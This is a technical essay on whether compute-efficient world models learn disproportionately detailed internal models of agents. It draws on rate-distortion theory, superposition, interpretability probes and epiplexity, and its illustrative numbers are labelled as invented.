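# Do compute-efficient world models learn disproportionately detailed internal models of agents?

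## What the question means and how it could be measured

A world model is a learned system that predicts what will happen next in an environment, often given an action. Engineers train such systems on driving video, computer games, robot data and text. Most of these environments contain agents: people, animals, game players and other things whose behaviour an observer can predict well by assuming that they have goals and act on their beliefs. The question is whether training a world model to predict well with limited compute leads it to model agents in disproportionate detail compared with everything else. Nobody seems to have tested that whole claim in a single experiment. The evidence is scattered across fields that use the same words for different quantities, so this section uses one example to define its terms.

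A fixed camera films a street where a walking pedestrian covers 1% of the pixels and the rest is road, shopfronts, parked cars and a tree in the wind. A model receives the last few seconds of video and predicts the next second. How much of the model's capacity should go to the pedestrian? If anything, 1% is too high a figure for the pedestrian's share of the scene. *Dynamic Occupancy Grid Prediction for Urban Autonomous Driving* (2017) divides the area around a vehicle into a grid, and moving objects of every kind account for only 0.25% of the cells.

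*Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, describes the usual parts of a world model. An encoder compresses past observations into a latent state, an internal summary that the model uses to make predictions. A dynamics component predicts the next latent state, and a decoder turns that prediction back into pixels or words. The agent model is whatever part of the world model represents an agent's goals, beliefs, skill or likely actions. Usually nobody designed it, and it need not be a separate module.

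Training adjusts the machinery to lower a prediction loss. With the common logarithmic loss, a model that gave probability *p* to what actually happened pays −log₂ *p* bits: one bit for an event it thought as likely as not, about 6.6 bits for an event it put at 1%. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (2026) splits the expected loss into two terms:

$$\text{expected loss} = H(Y \mid I) + \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^{*} \,\|\, q)\right]$$

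Here *H* is the uncertainty about the outcome *Y* that remains given the information *I*, and the other term measures how far the model's probabilities *q* are from the best possible ones, *p\**. Better modelling can shrink only this second term. If nothing in the video hints at whether the pedestrian will turn left or right at the corner, better modelling won't help predict the turn.

Capacity is the limited resources a model has for representing things, which people measure in parameters, latent dimensions or bits. These units do not convert at a fixed rate. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates that a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, stores 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter, while an earlier estimate was about 2. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per parameter in a different set-up.

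For the share that goes to one feature, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, offer an exact definition. If a layer represents feature *i* by the vector *W*ᵢ, the feature's capacity is

$$C_i = \frac{(W_i \cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

A feature with a direction to itself scores 1, and two equally strong features that share a direction score one half each. If we had the full list of features and their vectors, we could use the formula to answer the pedestrian question directly. Scherlis and colleagues have that list because they built a toy model, but nobody has one for a video predictor.

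### What "compute-efficient" can mean

A model can be efficient by having few parameters, by taking few computing steps per prediction (low runtime compute), or by needing little computation to train. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021) warns that these three measures can rank the same models differently. Sparse models, for instance, have a huge number of parameters but run as fast as much smaller dense models.

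A model can be efficient for its parameter count but inefficient in training compute. Looped transformers, which run one block of layers several times, are an example. In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) trained 116 language models to measure the value of each repetition. With four passes through the loop, a model with 410 million parameters predicts about as well as an ordinary one with 580 million, but takes as much compute to train as an ordinary one with a billion. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) explains that developers often train a small model on far more data than would be best for training compute alone, because a small model takes less compute to run afterwards.

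The distinction matters for agents because a model can predict a pedestrian in more than one way. It could store a table of habits (people at this kerb usually wait, people with suitcases usually hurry), which takes many parameters and few steps. It could instead estimate the pedestrian's destination and work out a route on every frame, which takes few parameters and many steps. A tight parameter budget might therefore favour the second method and a tight step budget the first, so a result obtained under one budget does not carry over to the other.

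*Looped World Models* (Lu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applies looping to world models and reports needing up to 100 times fewer parameters. Its model also makes more passes at difficult moments, such as a collision, and fewer at easy ones, such as an object in free flight. Researchers could therefore count the extra passes such a model makes when a person enters the frame. Because the count covers the whole scene, they would need to compare matched clips with and without the person to attribute the extra passes to her.

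### Disproportionate to what?

Whether the pedestrian gets more than a fair share depends on the baseline, and three are in use, mostly without anyone naming them.

The simplest baseline is the agent's share of the raw input, which is 1% for the pedestrian. A more demanding one is the agent's share of the reducible loss, the part of the prediction error that a better model within the same budget could remove. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) defines reducible loss more loosely, as everything that more data and a larger model could remove, but that definition is less useful for asking how a fixed budget is divided. The remaining baseline is the agent's share of what matters for decisions.

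The following numbers are invented to illustrate how the first two differ. Suppose a half-trained model loses 100 bits on each frame of the street video.

| Part of the scene | Share of pixels | Loss now (bits) | Irreducible (bits) | Reducible (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 1% | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Tree in the wind | 19% | 70 | 67 | 3 |
| Road, buildings, parked cars | 80% | 20 | 17 | 3 |

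The pedestrian accounts for 4 of the 10 reducible bits. A model that gives her 40% of its capacity has allotted her forty times her share of the pixels and exactly her share of the reducible loss, so the allocation is wildly disproportionate by one baseline and proportionate by the other. At 10% of capacity the verdicts conflict outright: ten times too much by pixels, a quarter of her due by reducible loss. (Her share of the reducible loss is a yardstick and need not be the best allocation, which depends on how much loss the next unit of capacity would remove.)

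The tree in the table causes most of the loss but warrants little capacity, because most of its fluttering is unpredictable. *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable* (2022) uses the same reasoning to choose training examples. It scores each example by its current loss minus an estimate of its irreducible loss, which comes from a small model trained on separate data. This excludes noisy examples, whose irreducible loss is high, and redundant ones, which the model has already learnt.

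Much ordinary video is redundant in this sense. *MV2MAE* (2024) notes that the static parts of a scene are trivial to reconstruct, since each frame nearly repeats the last. Any competent video predictor should therefore represent moving things in more detail than their share of the pixels would suggest, and finding that it does this for people would tell us very little about how it models agents. The version of the claim worth testing is stated in terms of reducible loss.

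In work on driving models, *ConsisDrive* (2026) observes that when every pixel counts equally in training, sky and buildings dominate, and small foreground objects fail to keep a consistent appearance from frame to frame. *Vista* (2024) describes the same problem with moving vehicles. Both observations can be true even though static video is redundant, because a tiny error on each of a million background pixels still adds up, especially early in training. The reducible share changes during training, so a study has to state when it measured this share.

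Still, training with a uniform loss gave the road users less detail than the engineers wanted, which is mild evidence against the strongest form of the claim, at least for models trained on pixels. Engineers usually fix this by changing the loss. Vista and *DriftWorld* (2026) put extra weight on moving regions, and ConsisDrive restricts the loss to foreground objects on a random portion of training steps. (ConsisDrive warns that doing so on every step can degrade the roads.) After such a change, a finely detailed pedestrian reflects the engineers' weights and isn't evidence of what an efficient predictor would have learnt by itself. The weights also follow motion, which is a poor proxy for agency. *ACWM-Phys* (2026), for example, scores predictions by an error that weights each pixel by 0.01 plus the largest change it undergoes during the clip, so a tree moving in the wind would get a high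 weight.

The engineers wanted a model's detail to be proportional to its importance for decisions. Chu and colleagues adopt that standard explicitly and judge a world model by the quality of the decisions it makes possible. *Navigation-Oriented Scene Understanding for Robotic Autonomy* (2021) applies it to single images. A robot does not need to understand the entire scene in detail, so training gives more weight to the ground just in front of the camera and the least to the outlines of objects. By this baseline, how much detail a pedestrian should get depends on what the model is used for. She may be nearly all that matters for a car about to turn, but she is irrelevant to a camera that counts free parking spaces. Training on rewards as well as pixels may move a model partly toward this standard, which makes it harder to tell what prediction alone would have produced.

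### Looking inside a trained model

Using any of the baselines requires a way to find out what a model represents. The most common tool is the probe, a small classifier or regression that predicts a chosen quantity from the model's internal activations. A researcher runs the model on many clips, records the activations at some layer, and fits the probe to predict, say, the pedestrian's direction of travel. If the probe succeeds on clips it has not seen, the direction is decodable from that layer.

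A probe can succeed even when the network hasn't computed the quantity being probed. A powerful probe may compute it itself from partial information, so researchers prefer simple, usually linear probes and compare them with a control. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a control in which a second probe learns randomly assigned labels, and only accuracy above that baseline counts. The quantity may also be readable from the raw input. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, call a representation learned only if no equally simple function can extract it directly from the input. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that a linear probe can also miss structure that a nonlinear one recovers, so its failure doesn't show that the network lacks the information.

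The larger problem is that a model may carry information it never uses. Testing for use means changing the activations and watching the output. In ablation, the researcher removes the information. If the probe reads along a direction *w*, the simplest version deletes that component from the activation vector *h* and lets the model carry on from the result:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

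If predictions of the pedestrian get worse, the model was using something along *w*. If they stay the same, the test is inconclusive, because the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. Other interventions add information instead of removing it. In activation patching, the researcher records the model's activations on a clip in which the pedestrian turns left, copies them into a run on a clip in which the pedestrian walks straight on, and checks whether the predicted path bends.

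Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used probes and patching on an image model trained to count shapes, and the two methods disagreed in both directions. In the final layers, a probe could read the total count from the image patches showing an object with over 90% accuracy, but swapping those activations changed nothing. In the middle layers, the probe read the count poorly, but swapping the activations for the same image patches changed the model's answer from one to two. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar gap in a language model with a probe for truthfulness. They split the activations into thousands of features and deleted small groups of them. Deleting features that ranked high for both the probe and the model's output flipped up to 27% of its true-or-false answers. Deleting features that ranked high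 only for the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%.

Researchers usually patch one place in a network at a time. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) proves that in idealised networks this can miss interactions between two places altogether. In the one published circuit where the paper tested this directly, the interaction was small, at about 2.6% of the typical effect. The limitation still matters for agents in particular, because goals and beliefs are supposed to interact. A pedestrian runs for a bus only if she wants to catch it and believes it is about to leave. A model that captures this might show up fully only when a researcher changes both the goal and the belief at once.

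Even if a quantity passes all these tests, the strength of its representation doesn't show how much of the network's capacity it uses. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small network to report two facts about a string of 32 binary digits. The easy fact was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether four others summed to an odd number. The network learned both perfectly. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy fact explained over half of the variation in the layer just before the output, while the hard one explained only about 5%. Computing the hard fact takes a larger network, so using the strength of a representation to measure capacity would rank the two in the wrong order. If a pedestrian's intentions are harder to compute than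 her location, which seems likely, the same mistake would make the model of her mind look smaller than it is.

### Position and mind

A model can track an agent's position without representing the agent's goals. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) separates a physical world model, which covers objects and their motion, from a "mental world model" of other people's beliefs, goals and intentions. The physical model is enough to predict most frames of the street video. For example, predicting where someone walking steadily along a pavement will be in half a second would be as easy as predicting the position of a rolling suitcase.

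Suppose two clips show a pedestrian at a kerb with the same position, speed and posture in the last frame. In the first, a van has hidden an approaching car from her the whole time. In the second, she has watched the car approach. A model that only tracks bodies has no basis for predicting different futures. A model that represents what she has seen should predict that she will step out in the first clip and wait in the second. However, a network could also make these predictions by learning a rule about vans and kerbs, without representing her beliefs. Testing for this would require new situations in which the rule and her beliefs lead to different predictions.

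Predictors sometimes represent simple mental states. Li and colleagues cite a network that an earlier team had trained only to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked the reviewer's sentiment, and when the researchers fixed that neuron's value, the network wrote favourable or unfavourable text depending on the value. This is a causal model of a writer's state of mind, but a very simple one that represents mood as a single number and includes no goal or belief about anything in particular. Most of the evidence from games and video doesn't show even this much. Researchers recover a player's coordinates or a car's path, which shows that the model tracks agents as objects, but the same probes would work on a ball.

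## How a learner divides limited capacity among the things it predicts

Suppose the street-video model has one more unit of capacity to allocate. Using it to model the pedestrian would lower the loss by 3 bits, while using it to model the shopfronts would lower the loss by 1 bit, so training pushes toward the pedestrian. But the first unit used on a thing usually helps more than the hundredth, so eventually another unit for the pedestrian would lower the loss no more than another unit for the shopfronts. At the best allocation, an extra unit would lower the loss by the same amount for everything the model represents. Otherwise, the model could predict better with the same total capacity by moving a unit to where it lowers the loss more.

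Write *L*ᵢ for the loss that thing *i* causes when the model spends capacity *C*ᵢ on it. At the best allocation of a fixed total,

$$-\frac{dL_i}{dC_i} = \mu \;\text{ if } C_i > 0, \qquad -\frac{dL_i}{dC_i} \le \mu \;\text{ if } C_i = 0$$

where *μ* is the loss that the last unit removes, and is the same everywhere. Scherlis and colleagues derive this condition for neural networks, with an extra case for features that already have all the capacity they can use. They need only two assumptions: more capacity never raises the loss, and some network realises every allocation that fits the budget. Nothing in the rule refers to agents. It doesn't even refer to how much loss a thing causes in total, only to how fast that loss would fall. The pedestrian could cause a tenth of the loss and still get no capacity, if the first unit spent on her removed less than *μ*.

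### Reverse water-filling

Rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of lossy compression, has a case simple enough to solve by hand. Imagine a scene made up of independent components, each of which varies around its average along a bell curve with variance *σ*ᵢ². Describing component *i* with a mean squared error of *D*ᵢ takes *R*ᵢ bits:

$$R_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{\sigma_i^2}{D_i}$$

Each extra bit cuts the error to a quarter, so for a component of variance 4 the first bit removes 3 units of error and the second only 0.75. Now let an error in component *i* count *w*ᵢ times in the loss. Minimising the number of bits plus a fixed price for weighted error gives

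$$D_i = \min\left(\frac{\lambda}{w_i},\; \sigma_i^2\right)$$

The level *λ* (the "water level" that gives reverse water-filling its name) is the error the solution allows in any component of weight 1. Penalizing error more heavily lowers *λ*. A component that varies by less than the allowed error gets no bits, and the model predicts its average. *Clear-Weighted Bit Allocation for Satellite Downlinks* (2026) uses this weighted version to allocate more bits to the clear parts of satellite images.

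Suppose a learner predicts 100 background components, each with variance 4, and one agent component with variance 1. If all components have equal weight and the water level *λ* is 2, each background component keeps an error of 2 and gets ½ log₂(4/2) = 0.5 bits. The agent component gets no bits because its variance is below the water level.

Errors about agents can last, though. If the model misjudges where the pedestrian is heading, its next 16 frames may all be wrong in the same way, whereas a misplaced leaf spoils one frame. Added up over the frames, an error about the agent then counts 16 times. With *w* = 16 the tolerated error falls to 2/16 = 0.125, and the agent gets ½ log₂(1/0.125) = 1.5 bits, three times as much as a background component. (The total rises from 50 bits to 51.5. Holding it at 50 would raise *λ* to about 2.04 and take roughly 0.015 bits from every component, including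 the agent.)

Whether the agent's 1.5 bits are disproportionate depends on the baseline. They are 2.9% of the total bits, which is more than the agent's 1% share of the components but less than its 3.8% share of the weighted variance.

It also depends on the size of the budget. A lower *λ* means more bits to spend:

| *λ* | Bits per background component | Agent's bits (share of total), weight 1 | Agent's bits (share of total), weight 16 |
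|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 (100%) |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 (0%) | 1.5 (2.9%) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 (0%) | 2 (2.0%) |
| 0.25 | 2 | 1 (0.5%) | 3 (1.5%) |

With a weight of 16, the agent gets the whole budget when the budget is one bit, and its share falls toward 1% as the budget grows. With a weight of 1, it gets nothing until the budget passes 100 bits, and its share then rises toward the same 1%. *Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Gaussian Vector Sources* (2024) states the general result for unweighted errors: under a very tight budget, only the components with the largest variance get any bits. So a small budget does make a model lopsided, which is a premise of the claim about compute-efficient models. But the bits go to whatever has the largest weighted variance, which may be the trees rather than the agent.

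Once the budget is reasonable, the logarithm limits how uneven the allocation gets, because doubling a weight adds only half a bit. If errors about the agent counted 256 times as much as errors about a background component, rather than 16 times, the agent would get 3.5 bits at *λ* = 2, seven times as many as a background component.

*SPECTRA* (2026) applies the same formula to the cache in which the language model Llama-3.1-8B keeps information about earlier words. With an average of one bit per coordinate, the formula assigns no bits to about a quarter of the 1,024 coordinates in one layer. People imposed this allocation on an already trained model, so the result illustrates the formula but isn't evidence that training produces such an allocation.

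### What the formula leaves out

For the question about agents, the most serious gap is that a predictor, unlike a compressor, can't see the thing it describes. It gains nothing by reserving bits for variation it can't predict from the past. If the past explains a fraction *ρ* of a component's variance, then *ρσ*² replaces *σ*² in the formula. Suppose the past explains a quarter of the background's variance, because leaves flutter unpredictably, and half of the agent's. The background's usable variance falls from 4 to 1, which is below the water level of 2, so it gets no bits. The agent's falls to 0.5, but with a weight of 16 it still gets ½ log₂(0.5 × 16/2) = 1 bit. *An Indirect Rate-Distortion Characterization for Semantic Sources* (2022) studies a related problem, in which the encoder sees an observation and must convey the hidden state behind it, and also arrives at water-filling with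 weighted levels.

The components also have to be independent. *On the Gaussian-Quadratic Rate-Distortion Function for Vector Sources with Individual Distortion Constraints* (2026) reviews the standard method for correlated components, which first rotates them into independent mixtures and then divides the bits among those. A pedestrian running for a bus would be spread over several mixtures, some of which also contain the bus, so her share of the bits would have no clear meaning.

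The formula also treats a bit about the colour of a coat the same as a bit about where its wearer is going. The colour is there in the pixels, but the model has to work out the destination, and computing a feature can take far more capacity than storing one. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes a theorem by Adler and Shavit that quantifies the gap for yes-or-no features. A layer can store which few of *d* features are active with a width that grows only as log *d*. A network flexible enough to compute any ordered list of *d* features, each true when two particular inputs are both on, needs on the order of *d* log *d* bits of parameters, though a network built for one particular list may need fewer. Goals and beliefs are surely harder to compute than these two-input features, so a tight limit on parameters could keep a model from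 learning them even where they would remove a lot of loss. Epiplexity, which the next section explains, is an attempt to measure structure under a limit on computing.

The formula gives the best allocation, which training may not find. *A Theoretical Framework for Rate-Distortion Limits in Learned Image Compression* (2026) treats the formula as an approximation for trained image compressors, because their encoders only roughly separate an image into independent parts. *Clear-Weighted Bit Allocation for Satellite Downlinks* uses it only to predict the direction in which a weight moves the bits.

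### Sharing neurons

The formula divides bits, but in a neural network the scarce resource is often the number of dimensions in a layer, which features can share. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their vectors overlap. This overlap causes interference, meaning that reading off one feature picks up traces of the others.

Scherlis and colleagues worked out the best allocation in a toy model. Its inputs *x*ᵢ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the network has to output the sum of *v*ᵢ*x*ᵢ², where *v*ᵢ is the importance of feature *i*. It has fewer neurons than features, so it can't get everything right. The optimal capacity is

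$$C_i = \frac{k-1}{k-3}\cdot\frac{v_i}{t} - \frac{2}{k-3}, \quad \text{cut off at 0 and 1}$$

Here *t* is a threshold that makes the capacities add up to the number of neurons, and *k* is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of a feature, which is high when the feature is usually zero and occasionally large. If every feature is present in 10% of inputs, and its values are evenly spread when present, *k* is 18. At that value, the network gives a full dimension to any feature with importance above *t*, ignores those below about 0.12*t*, and makes the rest share dimensions. If every feature is present in more than 60% of inputs, *k* falls below 3 and sharing never helps. The network then gives one dimension each to the most important features until the dimensions run out, and ignores the remaining features.

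Agents are absent from most frames of most videos, and in this model that helps them. Two features that seldom occur together seldom interfere, so a network can keep a rarely seen cyclist at little cost to anything else. (Because the model fixes every feature's variance at 1, rarity makes a feature cheaper to keep without making it less valuable. In real data it does both.)

These results date from 2022, and later work has mostly shown how much they depend on the set-up. Shi and colleagues point out that the capacity formula describes only the geometry of the vectors, not how accurately the network recovers a feature or whether it uses it, and that the optimal allocation is specific to this toy model, whose features are independent. They also review a 2026 experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, who trained 50 neurons to compute a simple function of each of 100 rarely active features.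 When training penalised the square of each error, the network computed half the features and dropped the other half. When it penalised higher powers, from 2.5 to 8, the errors were almost equal across all 100 features. With the fourth power, each feature used five to seven neurons and each neuron served ten to twelve features. Higher powers penalise large errors more heavily, so dropping a feature completely adds more to the loss. A small model could therefore drop a pedestrian completely under one loss but still represent the pedestrian, less precisely, under another.

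### Skills in order of use

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed instead that a network learns skills that it either has or lacks entirely. If every skill takes the same number of parameters and reduces loss by the same amount each time it applies, the best network of a given size has the most frequently used skills, and a larger one also has less frequently used skills. If the *n*-th most frequently used skill applies with probability proportional to *n*^−(*α*+1), the loss that remains above the minimum after *n* skills falls as *n*^−*α*, which has the same form as the smooth power laws that people observe when they enlarge real networks.

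Michaud and colleagues tested this on an artificial dataset with 500 subtasks, some far more frequent than others. In each subtask, the network had to report whether the sum of three particular bits, out of 100, was odd. They trained networks with between 10 and 500 neurons. Wider networks solved more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency, and each subtask went from unsolved to solved quite suddenly. If agent modelling worked like this, a slight increase in a world model's size could take it from no agent modelling to the complete ability.

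The evidence from language is looser. In the Pythia family of language models, the way loss falls with model size implies an exponent of about −1.08 for skill frequencies. To estimate the exponent directly, Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 words and word fragments that the smallest model predicted well and grouped them by the parameters each prediction depended on. The group sizes gave −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. On most words, loss fell gradually over several model sizes, so either most words draw on many skills or the skills aren't indivisible. Michaud and colleagues say indivisibility is probably their riskiest assumption. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that their model accurately predicts how loss falls with the number of parameters but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps.

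For agents, I think the more doubtful assumption is that all skills cost the same.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that inferring pedestrians' intentions reduces prediction loss by 3 bits on 2% of frames and takes 6,000 parameters, while tracking shadows reduces it by 0.1 bits on 60% of frames and takes 2,000. Both reduce the loss by an average of 0.06 bits per frame, but tracking shadows reduces it three times as much per parameter, so an efficient learner would learn to track shadows first.

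A rival account holds that small networks keep most features but represent them poorly. Shi and colleagues describe a 2025 argument by Liu and co-workers that, with strong superposition, widening a network improves it because the features it already represents interfere less with each other. Liu and co-workers' toy model predicts that loss falls in inverse proportion to width, an exponent of 1, and their fit to open-weight language models gave 0.91. Shi and colleagues note that this match doesn't identify the mechanism. On this account, a small world model would represent the pedestrian poorly, whereas on the other it might not represent the pedestrian at all, which matters for anyone looking for agent models in small networks.

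Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, tested the idea of competition for capacity on much larger networks: language models of up to 30 billion parameters and vision models of up to 5 billion. They looked for "Rosetta neurons", whose activity closely matches that of a neuron in a separately trained model. Their reasoning is that a neuron devoted to one useful feature should recur from model to model, while a neuron that mixes many features should not. They describe the allocation as

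$$\max_{s_r \ge 0} \sum_r w_r \log(1 + s_r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N$$

where *w*ᵣ is the importance of feature *r*, *s*ᵣ measures how cleanly a single neuron isolates it, *N* is the number of neurons and *κ* is a constant. The solution has the same shape as water-filling. Features below a cutoff in importance get *s* = 0, a feature twice as important as the cutoff gets 1, one three times as important gets 2, and so on.

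This model correctly predicts that the number of Rosetta neurons grows more slowly than the network. Doubling the number of neurons multiplied the number of Rosetta neurons by about 1.4 to 1.6. Untrained networks had few matches and no such trend. The model also predicts that larger networks isolate rarer features. In larger Pythia models, the text that most strongly activated the Rosetta neurons was more often code and mathematics, and less often general prose or conversation, although every model had trained on the same mixture of text. This counts slightly against the view that capacity goes to modelling people, since people feature heavily in conversation. But document type is a poor measure of agent modelling, and features that no single neuron isolates may still take up plenty of capacity.

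### Elements, boroughs and faces

In an earlier study of individual concepts, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds the model's activations from a few of them at a time. The researchers made dictionaries with about 1, 4 and 34 million entries, then took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and checked which had an entry.

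The more often a concept appeared in the training text, the more likely it was to have its own dictionary entry. The chance passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of entries in use. The largest dictionary used about 12 million of its entries, so its threshold was a little under one mention per 12 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The threshold was similar in all four categories, which included elements and vegetables as well as animals, the only agents. This is weak evidence about models of agents, because representing a word for an animal is very different from modeling what the animal wants, but it shows no special treatment for agents.

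This evidence also bears more directly on the dictionary than on Claude. A dictionary with a million useful entries will rebuild the activations best if it covers roughly the million most common features, whatever else Claude represents. The dictionaries were also trained on text much like Claude's own training data, so it is hard to tell whether a concept's frequency mattered in the dictionary's training or in Claude's. Templeton and colleagues found entries for only about 60% of London boroughs in the largest dictionary, although Claude could list them all. A concept without its own entry may still be represented by a combination of broader entries.

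In vision, researchers have paid most attention to faces. *A tale of two lexica* summarises work by Dobs and colleagues (2022), who trained two networks of the same design, one to identify faces and one to classify objects. Each did worse at the other's task than the network trained for it. A network trained on both tasks separated the two kinds of processing internally. Controls with other visual categories also showed separation, to varying degrees, so the tendency isn't unique to faces. The separation appears to be incomplete, because Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, report that networks optimised for both tasks come to see faces in inanimate objects, as people do.

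These experiments show that telling faces apart takes different features from telling objects apart. They don't show that a model trained only to predict would learn to tell faces apart, because the experimenters included face identification in the loss. A model of street video can usually predict the next second without identifying anyone's face. Finding units that respond to faces also doesn't show that training produced them. Song, Baek and colleagues (2020), in *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*, randomly shuffled the weights of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, compared its responses to faces and to 15 other classes of image, and still found face-selective units. Any claim that training has devoted capacity to agents therefore needs a comparison with an untrained network.

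### When agents win capacity

The value of a piece of knowledge about an agent, per unit of capacity, is roughly

$$\frac{f \cdot T \cdot w \cdot \Delta}{c}$$

where *f* is how many times per frame an occasion to use it arises, *T* is the number of frames it then affects, *Δ* is the loss it removes from each, *w* is the weight of that loss in training, and *c* is the capacity it takes up. Agents win capacity where this exceeds what the same capacity would earn elsewhere.

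How often an agent appears can by itself change whether a learner gives capacity to the agent or to something else. Suppose a pedestrian reaches a kerb once every 200 frames, and anticipating her choice saves one bit on each of the next 16 frames, an average of 0.08 bits per frame. If knowing how trees sway saves 0.02 bits on every frame, modelling the pedestrian saves more per unit of capacity unless it takes more than four times as much capacity as modelling the trees. On a quieter street, with one pedestrian every 2,000 frames, modelling her saves only 0.008 bits per frame, so the trees are the better use of the same capacity. Text differs because nearly every word has an author and often concerns someone else as well.

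Modelling an agent in detail is worthwhile only when a simple model predicts its behaviour poorly and a better one predicts it well, as with a person who keeps changing direction because she is following a map. A steady walker's path can be predicted without modelling her goals, and modelling goals doesn't improve predictions of someone whose choices depend on nothing in the video.

How long an agent's influence lasts depends on what the model observes later. The figure of 16 frames assumed that no later frame corrected the mistake. A model that predicts one frame at a time and then receives the real one will detect within a few frames that the pedestrian has turned left, so knowing about the turn in advance reduces its error only briefly. A model that has to predict the whole second in advance gets no such correction. Training on longer predictions should therefore shift capacity toward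 whatever has lasting effects, which includes goals but also the route of a road or the position of a wall.

The condition people control most directly is how much weight the loss gives each thing. A uniform pixel loss gives very little weight to a distant cyclist, who covers few pixels, even when the cyclist's next move is predictable and has lasting effects. Studies of world models in reinforcement learning have found models leaving out small objects for this reason. A loss on rewards or text could give the same cyclist more weight than the rest of the street.

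## Why limits on computation favour models of higher-level things

The rule for dividing capacity starts from a list of things to predict, but it doesn't explain why "pedestrian" should be on a model's list. A pedestrian is made of atoms that obey the same laws as the atoms in the shopfronts. With unlimited computing power, a predictor that knew those laws and the exact state of the street could work out what happens in the next second as well as the laws allow, without any concept of a person.

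The Game of Life runs on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. These rules produce recognisable things, such as the glider, a group of five live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. To predict a board of a million cells 400 steps ahead, a computer can update every cell 400 times, which takes 400 million updates. An observer without enough computing power for that can spot a lone glider and place it 100 cells further along the diagonal. But the observer has to know what gliders look like, how fast they travel and what happens when two collide, none of which is written in the rules. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that an observer with fewer computing steps often needs a longer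 program to predict equally well.

### Structure under a time limit

Their measure builds on the two-part code, which describes data by first writing down a model *H* and then writing down the data *x* with the model's help. The best model minimises the total number of bits:

$$L(x) = \min_{H}\left[L(H) - \log_2 P(x \mid H)\right]$$

A more elaborate model pays for itself only if it shortens the second part by more than it lengthens the first. Suppose the data record whether pedestrians at a kerb crossed or waited, and three models are available (the numbers are invented):

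| Model | Length (bits) | Bits per clip | Total, 10,000 clips | Total, 100,000 clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess at random | 20 | 1 | 10,020 | 100,020 |
| Predict from nearby cars | 2,000 | 0.5 | 7,000 | 52,000 |
| Also track what the pedestrian has seen | 6,000 | 0.3 | 9,000 | 36,000 |

With 10,000 clips the model of cars is best. With 100,000 it pays to model what the pedestrian has seen.

Finzi and colleagues add a time limit. They allow only programs that can compute a probability, or draw a sample, within *T* steps, and pick the best of those:

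$$P^* = \underset{P \in \mathcal{P}_T}{\arg\min}\left\{|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right\}$$

The epiplexity of the data is the length of the winning program, |*P\**|. The time-bounded entropy is the expected number of bits needed to encode the data given that program. If the third model in the table takes longer than *T* steps, the 100,000 clips have an epiplexity of 2,000 bits and a time-bounded entropy of 50,000 bits. If *T* is large enough to allow the third model, the figures for the same clips are 6,000 and 30,000. Epiplexity therefore depends on how much computation the observer can do as well as on the data.

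A pseudorandom generator is an extreme case. It stretches a short seed into a long string that no feasible test can distinguish from coin flips. With unlimited time, an observer could find the seed and describe a million bits of output briefly. Finzi and colleagues prove that for a limited observer nearly all of those bits count as random, while the epiplexity stays close to a small constant. They also prove, under a standard assumption from cryptography, that data with ever-higher epiplexity exist. However, the proof guarantees only logarithmic growth with the length of the data, which they say is far less than some natural data seem to show. The evidence that limited observers learn rich structure is therefore mostly experimental.

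Nobody can search all programs, so the experiments use neural networks of many sizes and estimate how much information training has put into each. A quick estimate is the area between the training-loss curve and its final value. A more rigorous method trains a student network on samples from a teacher network and adds up how far the two differ at each step. The quick estimate is usually several times larger, but the two methods tend to rank datasets alike. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither provides a signal that takes little compute and that a network could train on directly. For the question about agents, a bigger drawback is that both methods give one number for a whole dataset, so an epiplexity of a billion bits for street video wouldn't show how many of those bits concern pedestrians.

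### Gliders in rule 54

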